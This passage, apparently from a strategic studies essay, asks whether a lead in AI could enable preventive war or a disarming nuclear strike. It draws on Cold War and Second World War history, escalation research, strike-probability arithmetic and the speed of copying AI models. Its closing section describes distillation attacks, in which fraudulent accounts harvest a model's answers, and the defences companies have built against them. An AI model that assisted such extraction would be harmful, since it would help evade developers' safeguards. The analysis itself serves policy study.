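The US government also considered a preventive attack on the Soviet Union in NSC-68, a secret strategy paper that Paul Nitze of the State Department and a small team wrote in early 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test. NSC-68 rejected such an attack because most Americans would find it morally unacceptable. It also judged that the attack would probably fail, because the Soviet Union could absorb the bombing and still take over most of Europe and Asia.

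### The lead as a "wasting asset"

In the best-known account of this period, a 1988 article, the historian Marc Trachtenberg described the American lead as a "wasting asset", one that loses value over time. He showed that top officials worried constantly about when the Soviet Union would be able to devastate the United States, and that this worry influenced their willingness to take risks. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, he argued that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had believed.

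The American position was weak in 1950, when the United States had a few hundred bombs and had run down its other forces, but it recovered and was strong by the end of 1952. Trachtenberg (1999) argues in *Making Grand Strategy* that NSC-68 called for using this recovery to build such overwhelming strength that the United States could push Soviet power back without fighting, though most people remember the paper as a plan to contain the Soviet Union. But rearmament took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. Eisenhower cut military spending, and by the end of 1954 his administration had settled on an essentially defensive strategy.

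In a September 1953 memorandum to Dulles, Eisenhower wondered whether the cost of staying ready for war indefinitely might one day become so unbearable that the United States would have a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment it could choose. This is close to Powell's point about the cost of permanent deterrence. In the end, Eisenhower sought a cheaper form of deterrence, relying more heavily on nuclear weapons so that he could spend less on other forces.

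Trachtenberg's evidence suggests that important people in the United States considered attacking the Soviet Union, so the country probably did not hold back simply because no one had thought of it. The evidence also shows how hard it can be to use an advantage that shrinks over time, since the United States did not have enough atomic bombs to win quickly until after the Soviet Union had built some of its own.

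### Why the United States held back

The small number of bombs explains much of the restraint up to about 1949. A government with 13 weapons could not expect to defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union, particularly one that had just survived losing more than twenty million people. The explanation weakens every year after that. By the Korean armistice in 1953, the United States had more than a thousand weapons and had not used one since 1945.

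The Soviet army is a better explanation for the absence of a preventive attack. In 1948 the Soviet Union could not respond to an atomic attack by bombing American cities, so it relied, in effect, on the threat of occupying Western Europe. The plan of December 1949 assumed that the Soviet army could do this even while under atomic attack. A state that gains a decisive AI capability may likewise face an opponent that has no equivalent software but can still hurt something the state values.

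Allies restrained the United States in both Europe and Korea. They would have suffered most of the harm from a Soviet counterattack, and their opinion mattered because American war plans depended on air bases in Britain. If Attlee's government had refused to cooperate, a large part of the bomber force would have lacked suitable bases.

Truman's limited aims in Korea also gave him reason to hold back the atomic bomb. He wanted to restore South Korea, and later to get out on tolerable terms, and he could not justify risking a world war for either.

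Moral aversion is the hardest explanation to weigh. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Defense Department, lists several reasons why the United States did not exploit its atomic monopoly and ranks a strong moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important. This aversion was to attacking first with any weapon, so it would help explain why Truman did not bomb Moscow in 1948, but not why the United States did not use the bomb in Korea, where it was already at war.

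In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald offers a moral explanation for American restraint. She compared decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. The United States used the bomb only against Japan, even though none of these opponents could have retaliated with nuclear weapons unless an ally did so for them. She argued that over these decades people came to see any use of nuclear weapons as wrong, whatever the military benefit. This taboo did not exist in 1945, but by 1953 it was strong enough to constrain Eisenhower, who did not share it but expected political damage if he broke it.

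Some officials at the time thought their enemies had created the taboo. Dulles complained in 1953 that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others. *Containing the Atom*, an article on Nitze and his colleagues, argues instead that American policymakers deliberately sought a tradition of non-use between 1945 and 1950. This is hard to believe, because every American war plan from those years began with an atomic offensive.

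In a survey experiment published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how strongly the American public feels about the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Participants read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria, and the president could destroy it with either a nuclear or a conventional strike. In the version where both strikes were equally likely to work, only about a fifth of participants preferred the nuclear one. In the version where the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. Most of those who opposed the nuclear strike seemed to worry about setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States, which is more a practical concern than a moral one.

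Sagan and Valentino followed this up in 2017 with a story about a war against Iran, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die in an invasion. A majority of participants said they would approve of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city instead, even when the attack in the story would kill two million civilians.

These experiments show that the public's aversion is much weaker than the word "taboo" suggests, but leaders may feel differently. A president has to deal with allies, generals and the prospect of being remembered for the decision, which survey participants don't. The participants also answered almost seventy years after Hiroshima, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thought in 1953.

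The Korean case doesn't show which explanation is right, because both would lead to the same decision. The taboo discouraged use of the bomb, and the military studies had found few good uses for it. But the survey results suggest that moral restraint might have failed if the bomb had offered a clear route to victory. States would have less reason to hold back software that disables air defences than they had with the bomb. The software would have an obvious military use, it need not kill many civilians directly, and nobody has spent decades campaigning against it.

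### What nuclear superiority bought

A state that decides not to use a powerful weapon might still gain from it by making demands, but the Soviet reaction to the American atomic monopoly suggests that this is difficult. Stalin expected the United States to use the bomb to put pressure on him, and adopted what he called a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". At the first meeting of foreign ministers after Hiroshima, in September 1945, the Americans hoped the Soviet Union would be more accommodating, but it was more stubborn. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more careful about starting a war but less willing to compromise, because he feared looking easy to intimidate.

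Two studies in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* looked for a wider pattern and reached opposite conclusions.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied just over 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, all involving possible military force. In a compellent threat, a state demands that another change what it is doing, whereas in a deterrent threat it warns the other not to start. States with nuclear weapons got what they demanded about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for states without them. The difference mostly disappears when Sechser and Fuhrmann account for other factors, so they claim only that nuclear weapons do not help compellent threats succeed.

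They suggest two reasons. A threat works best when the state making it could take what it wants by force, but nuclear weapons are poorly suited to taking territory that a state wants to keep. A threat also works best when carrying it out would do little harm to the state making it, but using a nuclear weapon to win a minor dispute would bring condemnation and might drive other countries to arm. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, a nuclear power, and refused Britain's demand to leave. Argentina's leaders evidently did not expect Britain to drop a nuclear bomb on Buenos Aires, and Britain had to retake the islands with ships and infantry.

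Matthew Kroenig studied only crises between states that both had nuclear weapons. His dataset covers 20 crises from 1945 to 2001, divided into 26 pairs of opponents. He counted each pair once from each side, giving 52 observations. The side with more nuclear weapons achieved its main goals in about 54 percent of cases, and the side with fewer in about 15 percent. Kroenig sees a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. In his account, both sides would suffer terribly in a war, but the one with the larger arsenal expects to suffer somewhat less, so it can hold out a little longer. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the United States had about eight times as many weapons as the Soviet Union, according to the CNDP table, and the Soviet Union removed its missiles.

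Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether a specific demand succeeded. Kroenig asked which side got what it wanted from a crisis, so a state could win by defending the status quo, which is generally easier than forcing a change. Most of the targets in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data had no nuclear weapons, while all of Kroenig's did.

Both results have weak points. One covers only twenty crises, and counting each pair of states from both sides doubles the number of observations without adding events. The United States also had stronger conventional forces in many of the crises it won. In the other data set, nuclear powers may have needed to make explicit threats only against unusually stubborn targets, because other targets had already given way. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this statistically, but nobody can observe the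 threats that a state did not have to make.

Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute the poor record of nuclear threats to two weaknesses: nuclear weapons do little to help a state take territory, and using them would have serious consequences for the user. The air-defence software would help its holder take territory with fairly few such consequences, so the nuclear record probably understates what the holder could obtain by making demands. But the holder would have to prove that secret software works, whereas the United States did not have to prove that the atomic bomb worked after August 1945.

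### Germany's unused nerve agents

In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides when he discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. Tabun blocks an enzyme that muscles need to relax, and a small dose can suffocate a person within minutes. Two years later Schrader's group found sarin, which is even more toxic. Germany began making tabun at a large factory in Silesia in 1942 and had produced about 12,000 tonnes by the end of the war.

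For about three years Germany had a secret monopoly on the most lethal chemical weapon in the world. British chemists had studied related but much less deadly compounds, and the Allies learned about tabun only when they captured German shells in the spring of 1945.

German leaders seem not to have known that the Allies had no nerve agents. At a meeting in May 1943, Hitler reportedly asked Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director who worked on the German programme, whether the other side had nerve agents too. Ambros answered that it probably did. The basic chemistry had been in the scientific literature for decades, and German chemists had noticed that American journals no longer published research on some related substances. They suspected a secret weapons programme, but the Americans were actually keeping quiet about insecticides. The account depends heavily on what Ambros said after the war,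 when he had good reason to present himself as having talked Hitler out of using poison gas, but the mistake itself is plausible.

Germany had reason to hold back even without this mistake. The Allies had large stocks of older gases such as mustard gas, and Churchill had announced in May 1942 that Britain would use gas against German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. By 1943 the Allies had far more bombers over Germany than Germany had over Britain, and Germany did not have enough gas masks for its population. The German army also depended on horses, which are hard to protect from gas.

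Some Nazi leaders urged Hitler to use the nerve agent tabun as defeat approached, but he did not. Scruples probably don't explain this, since his government murdered people with gas in extermination camps during the same war.

Other governments did use chemical weapons when they had less reason to fear retaliation. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. In 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq had used tabun against Iran, which had little ability to respond in kind. Together with Hiroshima, these cases suggest that the opponent's ability to hit back matters more than the nature of the weapon.

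The German case also shows that a state can be deterred by a capability its opponent does not have. This could easily happen with software. A government that has secretly developed a way into its opponent's air-defence network cannot tell from satellite photographs whether the opponent has done the same. If it knows that thieves can copy such software, it has even more reason to assume that the opponent has it too. Whether that makes the government more cautious depends on what it fears. Hitler could expect gas attacks on German cities if he used gas first, so he had reason to hold back. A government that fears losing its own air defences to a sudden attack may instead strike first.

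### Does new technology cause escalation?

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2019) examined whether new technology makes wars escalate when they otherwise would not have. She distinguished between types of escalation during a war, considered how technology might contribute to each, and applied this framework to three Cold War cases.

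Talmadge found that technology is usually better described as an intervening variable in escalation than as an independent cause. When it is an intervening variable, leaders first decide for political reasons that they want to be able to escalate, and then look for weapons that would let them do it. When it is an independent cause, a new weapon changes what leaders want to do or frightens their opponents, and the war escalates for that reason. Technology was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely enough to produce it.

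One of her cases is MC 48, a strategy NATO adopted in 1954 that relied on massive nuclear retaliation against a Soviet attack. According to a South Asian Voices review of her article, NATO made this threat while the technology for carrying it out was still rudimentary. By the time better technology had made the strategy feasible, policymakers were becoming more cautious about escalation. If new weapons had been driving the strategy, the threats should have grown as the weapons improved.

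The case is strong evidence that better weapons do not automatically make leaders more aggressive. It is weaker evidence that technology has no independent effect, because the weapons themselves may have made leaders cautious. In March 1953 Eisenhower wanted to destroy the taboo on using atomic weapons. By July 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs, and his political aims had changed much less than the weapons had. That month he told Soviet leaders over dinner that a country using modern weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself".

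Talmadge later extended the research to earlier conflicts in which new weapons first appeared. A summary of one of her talks, CISAC's *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2023), reports a preliminary finding that new technologies have rarely been the main source of pressure to escalate. Where they did contribute, policymakers usually escalated deliberately, and seldom by mistake or accident. That would make deliberate escalation a bigger concern than inadvertent escalation when a state acquires a decisive AI capability.

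Kroenig also puts politics first. In an article on emerging technology and nuclear stability, he complains that too many studies of new weapons don't ask which states will have them and what those states want. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 roundtable, expresses more worry, pointing out that excitement about a new technology can affect decisions well before a crisis, when governments rush to test and field weapons because of what they have heard about them. If so, politics and technology are hard to separate, because beliefs about the technology help determine what leaders think they can achieve.

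The South Asian Voices reviewer applied the argument to India and Pakistan and found that it mostly held. Pakistan sent troops into the Kargil area of Kashmir in 1999, a year after testing nuclear weapons, but it was following an operational plan that predated the tests. In 2019 India bombed a target inside Pakistan even though it lacked the advanced French fighter that its prime minister later said he had missed. But the reviewer suspects that technology has a larger independent role there than it had between the superpowers. The two countries share a disputed border and trust each other very little, so a weapon that rewards striking first could put their leaders under more pressure.

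Talmadge chose her three cases to examine how technology and escalation are connected, and three can be enough for that. One well-documented case in which the threats came before the weapons disproves the claim that weapons always come first. But three cases cannot show how often technology causes escalation, or how likely it is to do so next time. The superpowers also never fought each other directly, so a case like MC 48 consists of plans and threats, and leaders might have behaved differently if their armies had been retreating. NATO's strategy also did not depend on any weapon that the Soviet Union could have copied overnight. American leaders had years to get used to losing their lead, and they spent much of that time deciding against war.

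## Whether AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation

The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter a state from using a military advantage, even a temporary one. A disarming strike would remove that threat by destroying or disabling all of the opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent could use them. The attacker could then escalate with as little fear of nuclear retaliation as the United States had in August 1945.

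Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to disarm a rival by the mid-2030s. Fearon disagrees in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. So do Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, specialists in technology and security policy, who went through the problem step by step in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

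The question is older than modern AI. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a study by Pimpale, mentions a secret American assessment from 1983 which found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was close to being able to disarm Russia, whose forces had decayed since the Cold War. They added in 2017 that accurate missiles and better sensors were making nuclear weapons harder to protect everywhere. In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND examined AI and concluded that its effect would depend at least as much on what adversaries believed it could do as on its actual capabilities.

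### Finding every weapon and reaching it in time

Nuclear powers use several kinds of launcher so that no single method of attack can destroy them all. The United States has missiles in underground silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also mount missiles on large trucks. Britain is an exception and relies only on submarines.

Missile silos are easy to find because they do not move, but they can withstand almost anything except a nearly direct hit. AI could help engineers design more accurate missiles, which could destroy a silo with a much smaller warhead. Pimpale thinks this could reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken a leader's moral objections to such an attack.

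A state that detects an attack can also save its silo-based missiles by firing them before the attacker's warheads land, which strategists call launch on warning. It can have time to do so because a missile needs up to half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. The attacker Pimpale describes would try to prevent this by firing from submarines near the opponent's coast, on low trajectories that could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. He estimates that leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to assess the warning and order retaliation. The opponent could shorten its procedures, but it would then be more likely to launch because of a false alarm.

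Trucks that carry missile launchers are hard to find, though easy to destroy once found. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and an AI model trained on pictures of launchers could search the images much faster. The attacker would also have to keep watching. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen ten minutes earlier, an area of about 314 square kilometres if it can drive in any direction. One minute after a sighting, the area is only about 3 square kilometres. The truck also keeps moving while the missile is in the air, so the attacker needs either a very fast missile or one that it can redirect in flight.

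Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the defender has cheap ways to protect its missile trucks. It can put netting over roads, build decoy trucks or drive the real ones faster. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area that the attacker has to search. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites to open gaps in their coverage, and none of these measures requires advanced AI.

Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. An AI system could combine faint evidence from many instruments, a technique called sensor fusion. This evidence might include underwater sound, the disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale suggests adding satellites that send laser pulses into the water. In clear weather,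 these might detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to 200 metres. Underwater drones would then have to follow it.

Winter-Levy doubts that drones could track submarines across a whole ocean. The attacker would need an enormous number of drones, most of which cannot operate for long, and would have to send some into waters the opponent guards. The opponent could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that it could also send out drones that imitate a submarine and adjust their signature as they go.

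The United States became good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale says the Americans could follow almost all of them. Winter-Levy accepts that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but does not think the United States could ever have disarmed it. An opponent's submarines can therefore be trackable for years, but even this may not be enough for an attacker that has to destroy all of the opponent's nuclear forces at once.

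An opponent would be easier to disarm if it did not expect an attack. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their missile trucks in garrisons, and most countries keep only some of their missile submarines at sea. An attacker that struck without warning would have to search for just a few submarines, and Pimpale considers this the most feasible version of the strike. In a war, the opponent would probably already have sent out its trucks and submarines. A state that gained a decisive AI capability during a war would therefore face an opponent that is especially hard to disarm.

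### Why 99 percent is not enough

Suppose the opponent has 100 launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance against each launcher.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 200 survives |
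|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | Below 0.01% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 98% |

To destroy one launcher, the attacker has to find it, track it, deliver a weapon that works and land that weapon close enough. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the attacker has only a 96 percent chance of destroying any one launcher and less than a 2 percent chance of destroying all 100. Firing more weapons helps with some of these steps. If one weapon has a 90 percent chance of destroying a launcher, two have a 99 percent chance and three have a 99.9 percent chance, provided their failures are independent. But extra weapons don't help if the attacker has mistaken a decoy for the launcher.

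The attacker also has to trust its own estimate. Fearon objects that a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can rehearse it against the real target. An AI system might calculate a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of about 100 launchers, which gives a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. If the attacker's leaders think it as likely as not that an undetected deception has reduced the chance for each launcher to 90 percent, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 45 percent.

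A leader might accept a few launchers surviving. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, there is a 92 percent chance that no more than two survive. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute about whether a partly successful strike is useful. Most academic specialists think it is useless, because even a few surviving weapons would do unacceptable damage. American governments have long pursued what they call damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If they are right, AI could affect a war well before it made a perfect strike possible, because a state that expects to lose fewer cities may be willing to take more risks. Kroenig's account of nuclear crises relies on the same reasoning. The damage a few surviving launchers could do also depends on their type, since a truck may carry one missile, while a submarine, by Winter-Levy's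 estimate, can carry as many as 200 warheads.

### Attacking the command system

The calculations above assume that the attacker succeeds or fails against each launcher separately. An attack on the opponent's command system would break this assumption, because many launchers depend on it for their orders. Suppose a cyberattack has a 99 percent chance of stopping all 100 launchers and a 1 percent chance of leaving all 100 able to retaliate. On average, one launcher can still fire, as before, but the chance that none can rises from 37 to 99 percent.

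The cyberattack does not need to be as reliable if the attacker combines it with weapons. Suppose again that the weapons have a 99 percent chance against each launcher. If a cyberattack also had an 84 percent chance of silencing the whole force for long enough to destroy it, the overall chance of complete success would be 90 percent. Without the cyberattack, the attacker would need a 99.9 percent chance against each launcher to achieve the same overall chance.

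AI already helps find weaknesses in software. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over an early-warning system outright, but that AI could find flaws that let an attacker confuse or delay one. As evidence, he cites Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

The disruption would have to last until the attacker had destroyed the launchers, but Fearon expects any damage to communications to be temporary. States can disconnect their most important computers from outside networks (air-gapping) and check orders against printed tables of random codes. The American command system has more than 150 parts, according to Lalwani. An attacker might also have to stay inside the network for months before the strike, and the opponent could discover the intrusion during that time.

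Some nuclear forces can retaliate without new orders. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system that passes on the authority to launch if the leadership has been cut off. A successful attack on communications with forces like these could itself set off retaliation.

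Shared weaknesses can also hurt the attacker. If one AI model searches for all the trucks, a new kind of netting that fools it may hide every truck it covers. The attacker's estimate of 99 percent per launcher might then be correct on average, even with a small chance of missing nearly all of them.

### Intercepting the survivors

Missile defence would allow the attacker to succeed with an imperfect strike. Suppose the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, and a 90 percent chance of intercepting the single missile fired by any launcher that survives. Each launcher then has a 0.1 percent chance of getting a missile through, the same as if the attacker had a 99.9 percent chance of destroying it and no missile defence.

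The United States is far from having a defence that could stop a retaliatory nuclear strike. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If their failures are independent, firing three at a warhead gives about a 91 percent chance of stopping it, so 44 interceptors are enough for 14 warheads. If each warhead travels with nine decoys that the defence cannot tell apart from it, firing three at every object takes 30 interceptors per warhead, so 44 are enough for only one warhead.

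AI could help predict a missile's path, distinguish warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But an AI model needs realistic data to learn what enemy decoys look like, and the enemy can hide that data or stage misleading flight tests. Winter-Levy says Americans are discussing a missile defense system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal as large as Russia's.

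States could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could approach a port, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities in advance. He points out that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia in 2025.

### Whether a lead in AI would be enough

Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike has not been feasible so far, but he thinks the obstacle is cost, not physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the opponent can overwhelm the defence by building more missiles. In his example, AI reduces the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the lagging country still pays $1 million per missile. The leading country could then build interceptors faster than its rival could build missiles. In his longer study, he imagines about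 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

The article's figures do not support the argument very well. It forecasts a tenfold fall in costs, but its example requires a hundredfold fall. With a tenfold fall, an interceptor would cost as much as a missile, even before counting misses and decoys.

Pimpale also uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much AI might save. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and production and delivery 31 to 51 percent. If AI made everything but production and delivery free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale gives reasons why they might. For example, a device that satellites use to work out which way they are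 facing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But a country would still have to build and launch 100,000 interceptors, and its opponent would see the launches.

Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to prepare the strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. He expects the attacker to win the contest of measures and countermeasures because its AI would let it invent new ones faster. But the defender has a much easier task because it only needs some of its weapons to survive, while the attacker has to solve every part of the problem at once.

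In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of a 2024 essay series, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would bring complete military dominance. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, producing sensors that can find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that can sabotage nuclear weapons, and robot factories that can build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

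His main historical comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years defeated Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost tens of thousands. But the coalition could win without destroying every Iraqi weapon. Its aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's truck-mounted Scud missiles, and a later official American study could not confirm that they had destroyed any mobile launchers. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but the case shows that an army can be badly outclassed and still keep its missiles hidden.

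Fearon complains that people can always imagine a threat with no answer if they may credit a future AI with any ability that physics allows. He prefers to ask what such a system could not do. It could not predict a commander's route if the commander chose it by tossing a coin in private. It might also be unable to combine sensor data well enough to find every weapon. Geist argues in a later book that this problem may be too complex for any computer. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less certain than Fearon, but they note that nuclear weapons rely on simple, old technology, which makes them harder to disable by hacking.

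The disagreement is partly about speed. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly the threatened state adapts. He and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive if AI improves gradually. They are much less confident that it would survive if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, although they expect armed forces to take longer than that to put a new capability to use.

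Winter-Levy also argues that an opponent will notice and respond if the attacker has to deploy large numbers of ocean sensors and missile interceptors, but may notice nothing if the attacker only improves its software for analysing data it already collects. A sudden improvement of this kind could expose mobile launchers before their owner knew it needed better decoys. It would not stop missiles from an undetected submarine, so on its own it would be most dangerous to a country with a small, land-based arsenal.

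### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders could still act on the opposite belief. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI and expect it to do.

A leader who believes that retaliation is impossible might invade or bomb targets that were previously too dangerous to attack, but the leader would have to be almost certain. In the earlier example of an opponent about to copy the software, fighting was worth 0.70 to the holder and bargaining at most 0.64. If the harm from nuclear retaliation were ten times the value of the territory, the holder would expect to gain from fighting only if it thought the chance of retaliation was below 0.6 percent. Even a strike with a 99 percent chance of complete success would be too risky. Fearon therefore seems right to consider a premeditated disarming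 strike unlikely, unless a leader is badly overconfident or cares about the dispute far more than this example assumes.

He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. Suppose a leader expects 100 units of damage if the opponent strikes first, and 10 units from the opponent's surviving weapons if his own country strikes first. Striking first then looks better if he thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 10 percent. The opponent's leader may be making the same calculation, and each has more reason to strike if he thinks the other is close to doing so. AI could make this worse even if it never made a perfect strike possible, because it would reduce the damage a country expects after striking first.

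A state that fears for its weapons can protect them in ways that make accidents more likely. It can rely more on launch on warning, or let junior commanders fire without approval. Goldstein and Salib also expect more states to consider systems that launch automatically unless someone regularly tells them not to. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically and immediately if an attack endangered its command system. Such measures may deter a deliberate attack, but they leave less time to discover that a warning is false.

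States may also fear a capability that their rival doesn't have, as German leaders seem to have done with nerve agents. In 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test, but some officials still refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over. The Modern War Institute article notes that a breakthrough in AI is unlikely to leave such clear physical evidence. It adds that uncertainty could sometimes make leaders more cautious about striking first, since they would be unsure whether the target was real.

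An attack on some of a country's nuclear forces does not always lead to nuclear war. According to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, Russia had warned that even a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. Ukraine nevertheless attacked Russian strategic bombers with cheap drones in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia still had its submarines and missiles, so Russian leaders had little reason to think that a disarming strike had begun.

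A state might be alarmed if a nuclear power used software to switch off its air-defence radars. The attacker may only want to clear a path for its bombers. But if the radars also help to warn of a missile attack, the state cannot tell whether this is the start of a disarming strike, and it may have only minutes to decide how to respond.

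## How quickly a military AI capability can be copied

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States, even though a spy had given it a detailed description of the American design in 1945. It spent much of that time finding uranium and building plants to turn it into plutonium. An opponent that steals an AI model does not have to produce a comparable material.

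Besides stealing the capability, the opponent might catch up by capturing a machine with the software inside, training its own model on the original model's answers, downloading similar software that a company has released, or doing the research itself. If the capability is a cyber weapon, the opponent might also reconstruct it from the traces of an attack.

### Theft and capture

Copying a model's weights is the quickest part of stealing it. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in a little over two hours. Gaining access to the weights is much harder and may take months. In 2024 a RAND team led by Sella Nevo described 38 ways to attack the systems that hold model weights, and judged that companies could not yet protect the weights against the most capable states.

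A model's weights can also leak without espionage. In February 2023 the American company Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. Armed forces face a similar risk if they install a model at many bases, because somebody could steal any of the copies.

Captured equipment has usually taken years to copy. In 1958 a Taiwanese fighter reportedly hit a Chinese aircraft with an American Sidewinder missile that failed to explode. The Soviet Union obtained the missile and had its own version in service within about three years. Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone in December 2011. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that, according to Israeli officials, copied the RQ-170's design.

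An adversary that captures a drone carrying an AI model might be able to copy its software much faster than its airframe. But the drone's designers can encrypt the model and make the drone erase the key when it crashes. The drone can also carry only a model small enough to run on its own chips. If a larger model in a distant data centre plans the attacks, capturing the drone will not reveal that model.

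### Training on another model's answers

An opponent that cannot get a model's weights may still be able to ask it questions. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Qwen, a Chinese model. Reuters describes their work in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese documents that The Straits Times published in November 2026.

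In 2026 American companies reported distillation on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It said it had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot had earlier denied building its models this way. Both accusers compete with Moonshot, and nobody has published account records that would let outsiders check their claims.

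People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and data. If the official is right, American companies could lengthen their lead considerably by keeping rivals from training on their models' answers, though Chinese companies would keep catching up anyway if the other factors matter as much as the two people suggest.

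In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new defences seemed to have reduced the data taken from its models by 90 to 99 percent. The defences mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers, which is especially useful for training other models. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. But IBTimes UK mentions unverified claims that Chinese companies turned to OpenAI's models instead. A defence that only one company adopts may not slow copying much.

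Distillation would be a poor way to copy the air-defence software in the running example, because the opponent can't send thousands of questions to a secret military system. But if the holder built that system on a commercial model, the opponent could distil the commercial model and adapt its copy for air defence.

### How far behind the followers are

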